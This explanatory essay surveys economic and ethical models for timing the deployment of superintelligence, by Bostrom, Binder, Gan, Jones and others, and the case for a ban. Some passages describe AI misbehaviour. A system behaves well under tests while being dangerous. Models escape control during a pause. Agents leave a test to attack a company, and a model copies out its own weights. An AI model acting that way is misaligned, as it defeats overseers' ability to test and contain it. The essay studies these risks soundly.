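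Faster technical progress can slow adoption. If the new technology improved by 4 per cent a year instead of 2, sectors should switch at the start only if the damage would be less than about 1.2 times their output. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a sector that could not switch back would suffer more each year. A short delay also sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Faster progress also widens the gap between the two technologies, which can speed up adoption at first, but Acemoglu and Lensman prove that the slowing effect eventually becomes stronger. Their proof assumes that the damage always exceeds what the new technology produces. Without that assumption, faster progress may bring adoption forward.

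Private firms adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector would correct this. A government that cannot set these taxes may still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI speeds up economic growth but brings a constant yearly chance of human extinction. A planner decides how long to run it and learns nothing by waiting. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, who discuss an earlier draft, the best length of time depends crucially on relative risk aversion and on whether the well-being that consumption can bring has a limit.

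A simplified version shows why. Suppose consumption c grows at a rate g while AI runs, the chance of extinction is x a year, and consumption stays constant after the planner switches AI off. One more year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) to each later year's utility, and has a chance x of losing all of it. The planner should therefore keep AI running as long as

u(c) / [c × u′(c)] < g/x

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while being alive matters as much as ever.

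Suppose that a year of life is initially worth 6 years of consumption, and that advanced AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. The planner should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1, that takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If the coefficient is 2, it takes four and a half years, and the total risk is about 4 per cent. Because estimates of this coefficient vary so widely, the model can justify very different policies.

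Running AI for longer always adds risk in this version. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may instead be passing through a dangerous period, able to build destructive technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and that faster growth could shorten it. Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner reached a similar result in 2026. As Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports it, faster technological development can lower the total risk if standing still is not safe. (This is the economist Li Gan, not Gans.)

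They distinguish state risk, which builds up with time spent at a dangerous level of technology, from step risk, which comes with each advance. Suppose a dangerous stage carries a hazard of 2 per cent a year, and the advances needed to get through it add 5 per cent in total. The chance of catastrophe is then about 14 per cent if the stage lasts five years, 22 per cent if it lasts ten and 36 per cent if it lasts twenty. These figures hold only if the danger ends with the stage and hurried advances are no more dangerous than slow ones.

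### When safety stops improving fast enough

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) combines the risks of waiting and of launching in a single decision about when to launch a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human. Until the launch, people remain exposed to other dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A successful launch would protect them from these, but launching may cause extinction. Safety work during the wait reduces that risk.

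Let p be the risk of catastrophe at launch, r the proportional rate at which safety work reduces it, and h the background hazard. Waiting a little longer raises the chance of a successful launch by r × p a year, but there is a chance h of losing that chance of success, 1 − p, to something else. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

r × p = h × (1 − p), or p = h/(r + h)

In other words, people should launch when the chance of success is growing, in proportion, no faster than the background hazard.

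If the risk is 20 per cent today and safety work reduces it at a rate of 10 per cent a year, a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year means waiting 30 years, until the risk is 1 per cent. A background hazard of 0.5 per cent means waiting about 14 years, until the risk is just under 5 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also pointed out that selfish actors should accept more risk, because someone who cares only about their own survival has to count ordinary causes of death as part of the background hazard. At a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, the formula gives an acceptable risk of 20 per cent, which is the risk today, so that person should launch now.

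### An operation for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops this point for everyone now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, because everyone will die anyway if nobody finds a way to prevent ageing and disease. Many other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations, whom a catastrophe would prevent from ever living, for later work.

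His first model asks whether to launch now or never. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the yearly chance of dying would be about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it lengthens life on average when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

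This is true if x is below 97 per cent. More generally, with m₀ and m₁ as the yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ as the quality of life before and after, the condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, with no gain in quality, the limit would be 33 per cent. If life also became twice as good, it would be 67 per cent.

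The 97 per cent figure compares launching only with never launching. Like the textbook rule for the widget factory, it leaves out the option of waiting, so it doesn't show which risks are worth taking today if the risk will be lower next year. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum, he recommended not fixating on the specific numbers.

### How long to wait

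Bostrom's next model lets safety work reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The result is Binder's rule with the yearly chance of dying as the background hazard, apart from a small correction for the years people live before the launch. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where r is again the continuous rate of progress (0.105 if the risk falls by 10 per cent over a year). The table gives the best delay in years, calculated from Bostrom's formula.

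| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Risk at which to launch | 69% | 32% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

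The delay is usually longest when progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, people die while waiting for little improvement.

In the last row, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. The planner waits about nine years and then launches with a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone. Another 30 years of safety work would cut the risk to 7 per cent, but more than half of the people alive at the time of launch would die of other causes in the meantime. The model treats the death of everyone at once as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Bostrom, replying to a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, said he would not argue that this person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one possible part of a more complex view.

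He adds other considerations one at a time. The next table covers a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year.

| What the planner takes into account | Risk at launch | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 19% | 9.4 |
| Also discounts future years at 3% | 15% | 11.3 |
| Also expects life after the launch to be twice as good | 25% | 6.7 |
| Also values extra years less, the longer the life | 21% | 8.4 |

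The quality of life after launch has a limited effect on the wait. Even if that life were infinitely better, the planner in the third row would still wait about three and a half years, because the chance of reaching it would still be improving quickly.

The best date also depends on a person's age and health. In the first version of this example, someone with 10 years to live should want a launch within four months, and someone with 60 years to live should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off would therefore bring the date forward, since they include many old and sick people. Medical progress without superintelligence would delay it. If ordinary medicine reduced mortality to the level expected after a launch, the only remaining reason to take the risk would be a better life.

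### Safety work after the system exists

In the models so far, safety work proceeds at a constant speed. Bostrom thinks it will be most productive just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it, because they can then study the system and use its abilities to help. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at the pace from before the system was built, and then very slow progress.

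For example, suppose that once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 90 per cent a year for four months, 50 per cent a year for the next twelve months, 10 per cent a year for five years, and 1 per cent a year after that. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the planner should pause for 16 months and launch at a risk of about 12 per cent. The same reduction would have taken almost 14 years before the system existed, when the risk was falling by 10 per cent a year. The pause should last four months if the initial risk is 5 per cent, and just under three years if it is 95 per cent.

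Building the system sooner can therefore be worthwhile, because the productive period then starts earlier. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In all these versions the risk falls on a known schedule, so the planner learns nothing that could change the decision, and there is no quasi-option value (QOV). Bostrom's last version adds QOV. The planner thinks the new system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

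After two such rounds of safety work, the planner would put the risk at 32 per cent without tests, 13 per cent if the system passes both tests, and 56 per cent if it fails both. The planner should launch sooner after two passes than after two failures, so the best plan lets the launch date depend on the test results instead of fixing it in advance. Bostrom finds that testing always increases the expected value, in some cases by shortening the wait and in others by lowering the risk at launch.

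The tests can separate a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but not a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans after a failure. The model also assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its true risk, so a dangerous system that behaved well under testing would undermine the result.

### Would the planner ever launch?

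One objection to Bostrom's approach is that the planner would never act. If the optimal delay in the model is three years today, and the average person still has 40 years to live next year, the optimal delay then would seem to be three years again, and so on forever.

The recommended delay gets shorter each year because the risk falls. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the recommended delay is 9.4 years. A year later the risk is 45 per cent and the recommended delay is 8.4 years. The planner launches once safety work has reduced the risk to a fixed level.

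The objection is right if safety work keeps failing to reduce the risk. If the risk is still 50 per cent a year later but the planner still expects it to fall by 10 per cent a year, the optimal delay in the model is again 9.4 years. If this happens every year, the planner never launches. A planner who lowers the forecast after these failures may instead make a very dangerous launch. With expected progress of 1 per cent a year, the optimal choice is to launch at once, and with no expected progress, it is to launch at any risk below 97 per cent.

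Bostrom considers two other ways delay could become permanent. People may keep putting off a launch, as a swimmer puts off entering cold water, because they discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant one. Each new generation of leaders may also prefer to wait because they are fairly young and healthy. He thinks competition would probably prevent permanent delay, but worries that it could happen under a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

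The first danger is small in his basic model. If there is one chance to launch each year and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, a consistent planner launches when the risk is 19.6 per cent. A planner who gives everything after the first year only a tenth of its normal weight launches at 18.7 per cent. The difference is small because a life of 1,400 years is such a large gain that impatience about one year hardly matters. The model leaves out the motives of leaders who would be blamed for a failure but gain little from a success, and who might hesitate for much longer.

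### When a month of delay helps and when it harms

Bostrom recommends pausing late, once the system exists, but Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds that earlier months of delay are usually worth more. Gan's model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work. In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI. The model's figures follow judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

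Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger. A month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of the danger still ahead. During a pause, the developer makes no new advances, so only the state risk of the existing model remains. The value of a short pause, per month, is

v = m × A − w

where m is the rate at which knowledge grows, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the model that already exists. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month is worth about 0.117. A pause of one month then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 72 per cent, and a pause of a year lowers it to 40 per cent, if the developer afterwards follows the same path as before.

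A one-month pause becomes less valuable as development proceeds, because the existing model becomes more dangerous and there is less danger ahead for new knowledge to reduce. From month 15.9 of the 18, a pause raises the risk. That point comes at month 16.7 if the developer moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, and at month 14.8 if all computing power goes to customers. Three-quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months, so a developer that pauses only when the danger is obvious may have waited too long.

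Gan and Bostrom disagree on two points. Bostrom expects safety work to become much more productive once the system exists, while Gan's basic scenario assumes that it is equally productive throughout and that knowledge gained from early models fully protects later ones. Gan tested both assumptions with a one-year pause that moves research computing power to safety. If safety work becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to pause is still at the start. If half of the knowledge is lost along the way, the best time is month 2. If both happen, the best time is month 9, and the pause cuts the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

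Bostrom's and Gan's models also differ on whether a powerful system is dangerous while its developers are still studying it. In Bostrom's main models, the only downsides of a pause are that people face the ordinary chance of dying and get the benefits later. In Gan's, the existing AI system can escape control during the pause. Bostrom also considers a version in which near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous, and finds that doubling the yearly chance of dying shortens the best pause only modestly.

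Delay can increase the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model if safety research achieves nothing. Limiting the share of computing power that goes to capability research then only prolongs the time spent with dangerous models, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. One such limit, which extends the 18 months to 30, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A complete one-year pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the developer resumes with more chips and gets through the most dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe. If hurried advances are disproportionately dangerous, even the early pause may add risk.

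Gan mainly asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to keep the hazard in any month to about 5 per cent, and to keep the delay to a year so that a rival does not catch up. Like the maxmin rule, the approach is based on the worst case, here the lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out.

By the end, the unprotected hazard would be 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. At the expected productivity, that takes 17 months even if all computing power goes to safety. Since only 30 months are available, no rule can keep both promises if productivity may be less than 57 per cent of the expected level. A plan that spends the first year entirely on safety, and then repeats the normal path with all spare computing power on safety, keeps both if productivity is at least 69 per cent of that level.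 At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, but customers receive no services until the 30 months are over.

These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments and are not estimates. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the period ends. Nobody has yet measured how much safety research reduces risk, and evidence on that would help a regulator more than refining the formulas.

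### What makes the best date earlier or later

| Assumption | Effect on the best date | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Users may be unable to withdraw a harmful technology, and news comes with time | Later, starting with the least dangerous uses | Acemoglu and Lensman |
| Damage grows with the technology's capabilities | Later, especially if it improves quickly | Acemoglu and Lensman |
| Extra consumption soon loses its value | Less use of AI | Jones |
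| Other dangers threaten humanity during the wait | Earlier | Binder; Trammell and Aschenbrenner |
| Only existing people count, and success would greatly lengthen their lives | Earlier | Bostrom |
| Ordinary medicine will soon lengthen life | Later | Bostrom |
| Safety improves at a moderate rate from a high initial risk | Later | Bostrom |
| Safety improves very quickly or very slowly | Earlier, in most cases | Bostrom |
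| Safety work is most productive once the system exists | Build sooner, then pause | Bostrom |
| Tests reveal how dangerous the system is | Depends on the results | Bostrom |
| Early safety knowledge protects later models | Pause early | Gan |
| Existing models are dangerous during a pause | Avoid late pauses | Gan |

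## What deploying AI and not deploying it would each foreclose

In Bostrom's models, a planner may launch superintelligence at a risk most people would find appalling, because the planner counts everyone who would die during a delay but not people who might be born later. Advocates of a ban start from the permanent losses a failed launch would cause, but deaths during a delay are also irreversible.

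### What deployment could close off

Extinction is the worst of these losses. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want a worldwide ban. According to Bostrom, though, they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

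Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, describe how such a ban could work in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think humanity would probably survive the other dangers of AI, such as mass unemployment, new biological weapons and wars between states. They see a "greater and more irreversible risk" that AI systems become able to disempower humanity permanently.

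Their reason is that developers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line. Training instead produces billions of numerical values, which nobody can read to predict what the system will do or adjust to give it a chosen goal. Developers have also failed at easier tasks, such as stopping users from tricking systems into giving forbidden answers. Scher and colleagues would therefore halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people went on using existing AI.

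The size of the risk is a matter of opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. No one has a track record of predicting such events.

Humanity might also survive but lose the ability to change course because some set of values or institutions becomes fixed for good, which is called lock-in. Tyrannies have ended partly because rulers die and because soldiers and officials can refuse to obey. Rulers who had AI systems to do that work would need far fewer people to cooperate, and the systems could pursue the same aims indefinitely. One reader who commented on Bostrom's paper argued that it is becoming more likely every day that powerful people will make AI obey them and use it to rule everyone else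 forever.

Bostrom's models treat death as the worst outcome. Suppose some launches would instead lead to 1,400 years of life as bad as the hoped-for life is good. A 10 per cent chance of that outcome would reduce the expected value of launching by as much as a 20 per cent chance of death.

According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks humanity should undertake a "long reflection" before irreversible projects such as AGI. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested it might last a million years. Lock-in would be a reason for a long reflection even if AI could not kill anyone, because a society that fixed its values too early would keep its mistakes.

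### What not deploying could close off

In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could keep them alive, delaying it forecloses the chance to save those who die in the meantime.

The world has a little over 8 billion people, so a 10 per cent chance of extinction means about 800 million expected deaths, or roughly 13 years of deaths at the present rate. If only people now alive count, and if superintelligence would prevent nearly all ordinary deaths, a halt that completely removed a 10 per cent risk could last at most about 13 years before the deaths it allowed exceeded the expected deaths it prevented. A higher risk or some concern for future generations would be needed to justify a halt of several decades.

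But Bostrom's basic models overstate the harm of a short delay. They give everyone a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, while the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.8 per cent of those alive. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula with the lower death rate implies that people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent instead of 19. For a delay of ten or twenty years, the right threshold lies between the two, because today's population will age and its death rate will rise.

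Other catastrophes that superintelligence might have prevented, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could happen during the wait. In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom added that a collapse from which humanity later recovered would still be devastating for the people who lived through it.

Delay might also bring lasting stagnation. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, and argues that a pause would shut off the source of nearly all growth. That claim is a forecast, since economies grew for two centuries without AI. The kind of ban that Scher and colleagues propose would also leave existing systems in use. The comparison with electricity leaves out the risk that a pause might reduce, since nobody in 1880 had reason to fear that electricity would end the human race.

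Finally, Bostrom fears that a brief pause could harden into a permanent ban, and then nobody would ever receive the benefits.

### Whose futures count

On a person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, only the interests of existing people count. On an impersonal view, the interests of everyone who might live count, including people whose existence depends on the choice. Bostrom has written influential papers from both views.

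Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, concluded that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would justify delaying space settlement by over 10 million years. The group of galaxies that includes our own has about 10 trillion stars, and each might support 10 billion people, so every second of delay in settling them loses the potential for more than 10 trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. The 10-million-year figure is 1 per cent of a billion years.

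The result depends heavily on the discount rate. If people value each year's benefits 1 per cent less than those of the year before, an endless future of constant value is worth only 100 years of present benefits. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth about one year of delay. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but the rate would have to be very small.

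In 2003 he also considered the person-affecting view. If some people now alive might live long enough to share in such a future, someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first. His 2026 paper works out that trade-off in detail.

The next table shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce a 20 per cent extinction risk to be worthwhile under each of the two views. The last two rows assume that a successful launch would extend life expectancy to 1,400 years.

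| Whose futures count | What happens during the year | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years | No other danger | Less than 0.0000001 |
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years | 0.1% chance of extinction from another cause | 0.08 |
| People alive today | 0.8% of them die | 0.6 |
| People alive today | 2.5% of them die, as Bostrom assumes | 2.0 |

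The second row shows that the impersonal view does not favour waiting forever, because other dangers threaten future generations too.

Many people hold neither view in its pure form. A reader of Bostrom's paper recalculated his model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 to about 6 per cent. Average life expectancy drops from 1,120 to 1,008 years, but the loss is uneven, because in the model about a quarter of the people now alive would die during those 11 years.

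Some utilitarians accept the impersonal view but still reject the case for delay. They argue that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave nothing behind, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own civilisation, and an impartial observer should count those systems' lives if they were good. Critics reply that nobody knows whether AI systems would have experiences or care about anything worthwhile. The impersonal case for delay therefore depends on a judgement about what would come after humanity. The possibility of a good AI civilisation is still a poor reason to hurry, because people might learn more about AI experience by waiting and could not reverse their own replacement.

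### Objections to counting only living people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish conclusions that favour haste and then tell critics he was only working out what one view implies. Haggstrom also objects that the paper measures well-being and largely ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom never mentions.

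Bostrom regards the person-affecting view as only part of a fuller ethics, and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When another critic objected that the paper's surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences, he answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer the objection about consent, because a launch would impose the operation on billions of people who might refuse it.

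Readers also disagreed about how much people care about future generations. One pointed out that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe even if everyone alive stayed happy. Another cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. None of this evidence shows how much people would sacrifice, which the earlier calculation about a tenth of life expectancy requires.

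Another objection concerns Bostrom's finding that an immediate launch raises life expectancy unless the risk exceeds 97 per cent. He allows in a footnote that the risk could also mean the expected share of people who die. A 97 per cent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as certain death for 97 per cent of people and a very long life for the rest. The second is better if future generations matter at all, since the survivors could have descendants, yet most people would consider choosing it monstrous. Bostrom replied that the 97 per cent figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong for reasons that a comparison of outcomes leaves out. If so, those reasons may also apply to exposing people to the risk of a deadly launch, and life expectancy alone cannot determine the launch date.

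Even people who count only those alive today may disagree about how much a longer life is worth. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which life beyond about seventy adds little. Young people would then have the most to lose from a failed launch and old people would have little to gain from a successful one, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view because illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove, explain much of its appeal. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study suggests that old people value their remaining time, but the researchers did not ask whether they would risk other people's lives to extend it.

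### Is delay the more reversible choice?

For humanity as a whole, delaying advanced AI is easier to reverse than deploying it, because people can deploy a system later but cannot undo an extinction it causes. For someone who dies before deployment, however, the delay is as irreversible as a catastrophic deployment.

A failed launch kills everyone and ends all later choices, while a year's delay leaves more than 99 per cent of the people now alive able to choose again. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the delay grows. After several decades, many of those who could have benefited are dead, and more of the gains go to people not yet born. A person-affecting view does not count those gains, so on that view a long delay is far less reversible than a short one.

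The case for delaying AI depends on people using the time to learn about it or to make it safer. Waiting has no quasi-option value (QOV) unless it brings information that could change the decision. Some critics object that the same preference for keeping options open would have meant postponing the Industrial Revolution in 1760. But a delay then would have brought little useful information, because hardly anyone was in a position to study what industry would do.

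### Can successors be trusted with the choice?

The usual calculation of quasi-option value assumes that whoever decides later has the same aims as the person who waited, and acts on what was learned during the delay. If the delay lasts for decades, other people will make the decision. They may ignore the new information, have different aims, or no longer be free to choose.

In the earlier example of the patient, operating at once was worth 60 and waiting for a perfect test was worth 77. The second figure allowed for a 90 per cent chance that the operation would still be possible and a 5 per cent reduction for the delay.

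Now suppose other people will decide after the test. If they ignore two warnings out of three, the perfect test is only as useful as one that detects a third of the bad cases, and waiting is worth slightly less than 60. If they heed every warning but, out of caution, also refuse a quarter of the operations that pass the test, waiting is worth about 58. Either fault alone makes acting now the better choice.

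The same doubts apply to the people deciding now. A company that expects to profit from a launch may underestimate the danger, and may find it convenient to believe that its successors would choose badly. Distrust of successors is a reason to act early only if today's decision-makers are more reliable.

Today's choice also affects who the successors will be. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause may require a powerful control apparatus that pushes society towards totalitarianism, and that a national security exemption would move AI work to the military. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, but think the risk on the present course is greater. Early deployment could also concentrate power in whoever controls the systems. Nobody has good evidence about which danger is greater.

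Trust in successors also matters to the argument in *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living. If later generations filled the galaxies with misery instead, preventing extinction would do harm and postponing settlement would do good. One reply is that survivors could discover this and stop, whereas extinction is permanent. But that works only if the people with the power to stop want to, and a tyranny that caused the misery might not.

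### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom mainly about facts. If superintelligence built with present methods is almost certain to kill everyone, launching it now shortens lives even by Bostrom's simplest calculation. But Scher and colleagues also call a 10 per cent risk unacceptable. At that level of risk, the case for a halt lasting decades depends on values as well as facts.

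| Position | Facts in dispute | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence until it is safe (Yudkowsky and Soares; Scher and colleagues) | How likely extinction is, and how long safety research will take | If the risk is only 10%, future generations must count |
| Build it soon, then pause briefly (Bostrom in 2026) | Whether success would greatly lengthen life, and how fast safety improves | Only existing people count |
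| Accept a very long delay for a small cut in risk (Bostrom in 2003) | Whether humanity could last for billions of years, and whether delay reduces the risk | Possible future people count fully, with almost no discounting |
| Obtain consent first (Haggstrom) | What risks most people would accept | Nobody may impose such a risk without broad agreement |
| Hurry, even on an impersonal view | Whether AI successors would have good lives | Human survival has no special importance |

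People who agree on every fact may still choose very different deployment dates. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and safety work cuts it by 10 per cent a year. In Bostrom's basic model, which counts only existing people, the best wait is about eight months. With an impersonal view and a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from other causes, Binder's rule gives about 29 years. If safety work halved the risk every year instead, the best wait would be 2.6 years in Bostrom's model and about 7 years under Binder's rule. Faster safety research would therefore greatly reduce the disagreement, even if neither side changed its values.

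## Whether a later stop or a later start would still be possible

Bostrom's advice to build superintelligence soon and then pause assumes that developers will be able to stop, while a ban until the technology is safe assumes that people will be able to start again. Both plans depend on a later decision, and organisations often fail to make such decisions when they should.

### Projects that nobody abandons

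In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), Adner and Levinthal criticised managers for treating any investment made in stages as a real option. Paying in stages limits a firm's losses only if the firm stops paying after bad news. The widget firm's plan with a $40 trial was worth $346 because the firm would drop the factory if the price turned out to be low. Building it anyway at that price would lose the firm $227 in today's money. If the chance of that mistake is above about 41 per cent, the firm would do better to skip the trial and build at once.

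Adner and Levinthal give several reasons why firms keep projects going. A trial can show that a product sells but not that it never will, because it might do better with more money, a new design or different buyers. They call this the "impossibility of proving failure". Most research projects also lack the expiry date that a financial option has. Executives who oversee many projects can absorb the loss of one, but ending it may damage the careers of the people who run it. Managers at one high-technology firm spoke of a "death row" of projects that kept being reprieved after the firm had agreed to end them.

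As a remedy, they propose fixing milestones, deadlines and target markets in advance. A firm that does so may throw away useful discoveries it did not expect. They also doubt that a whole firm can bind itself, because it may later have good reason to break its own rule. Head office can more easily impose a rule on a project team.

A reply in the same issue, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), argued that firms persist with failing projects mainly when they are not under pressure from profit and competition, and that they need to stay flexible about when to use an option if returns are volatile. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, answered that their critics treated stopping as a detail of implementation and ignored the drawbacks of strict stopping rules. If the critics are right, a government would find it harder than a company to stop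 an AI project.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a related problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, change has become slow and expensive, as with a motorway after a city has grown around it.

People can stop a harmful technology only if they recognise the harm and can still withdraw the technology, so the chance of stopping it is roughly the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second. Suppose a technology has a 70 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 30 per cent chance of bringing a loss of 300. If it can't be withdrawn, releasing it has an expected value of −20. The table assumes that people review the technology once, and that withdrawing it then would prevent the whole loss.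 The percentages are invented.

| Date of review | Chance of recognising the harm | Chance that withdrawal is still possible | Chance of stopping a harmful technology | Value of releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | −11.5 |
| Year 5 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 7 |
| Year 15 | 90% | 15% | 13.5% | −7.9 |

Releasing the technology is worthwhile only with a review in year 5, although people know far more by year 15.

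Collingridge also suggested ways out of the dilemma. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists several that later writers neglected, such as keeping alternative technologies available and preferring many small installations to a few large ones. If such measures kept withdrawal as easy in year 5 as in year 1, releasing the technology in the example would be worth about 23 instead of 7.

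Late regulation has worked better than the dilemma implies. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industrial democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulation cleaned them up. That worked because engineers already understood pollution and the environment could tolerate the delay. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to understand, but a small number of competent organisations ran them and could build in several layers of protection. Training the most advanced AI resembles nuclear power in that few companies do it. But many people use AI, and that use fits the article's description of the hardest cases, in which the technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined and the risks depend on how people respond.

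### How far each kind of release can be undone

Decisions about AI differ greatly in how far anyone can reverse them.

| Decision | Who could stop it later | What stopping would not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Test inside the company | The developer | Damage that the system did outside during the test |
| Access through the provider's servers | The developer, by switching off the service | Harm already done with it, and what users have learned from it |
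| Deep integration into firms and states | Each user, after rebuilding the old way of working | Lost skills, and the cost of changing twice |
| Publication of the weights (the numbers that make up a model) | Nobody | The copies that other people hold |

A system can move down this table without anyone deciding it should. A provider can switch off a chatbot in a day, but a hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to do the chatbot's work cannot replace them as quickly.

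Even an internal test is not fully reversible. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents left a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a sufficiently powerful model might copy its own weights out of the company's computers before it finishes training. If that happened, an internal test would be as hard to undo as publishing the model.

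### The release ladder

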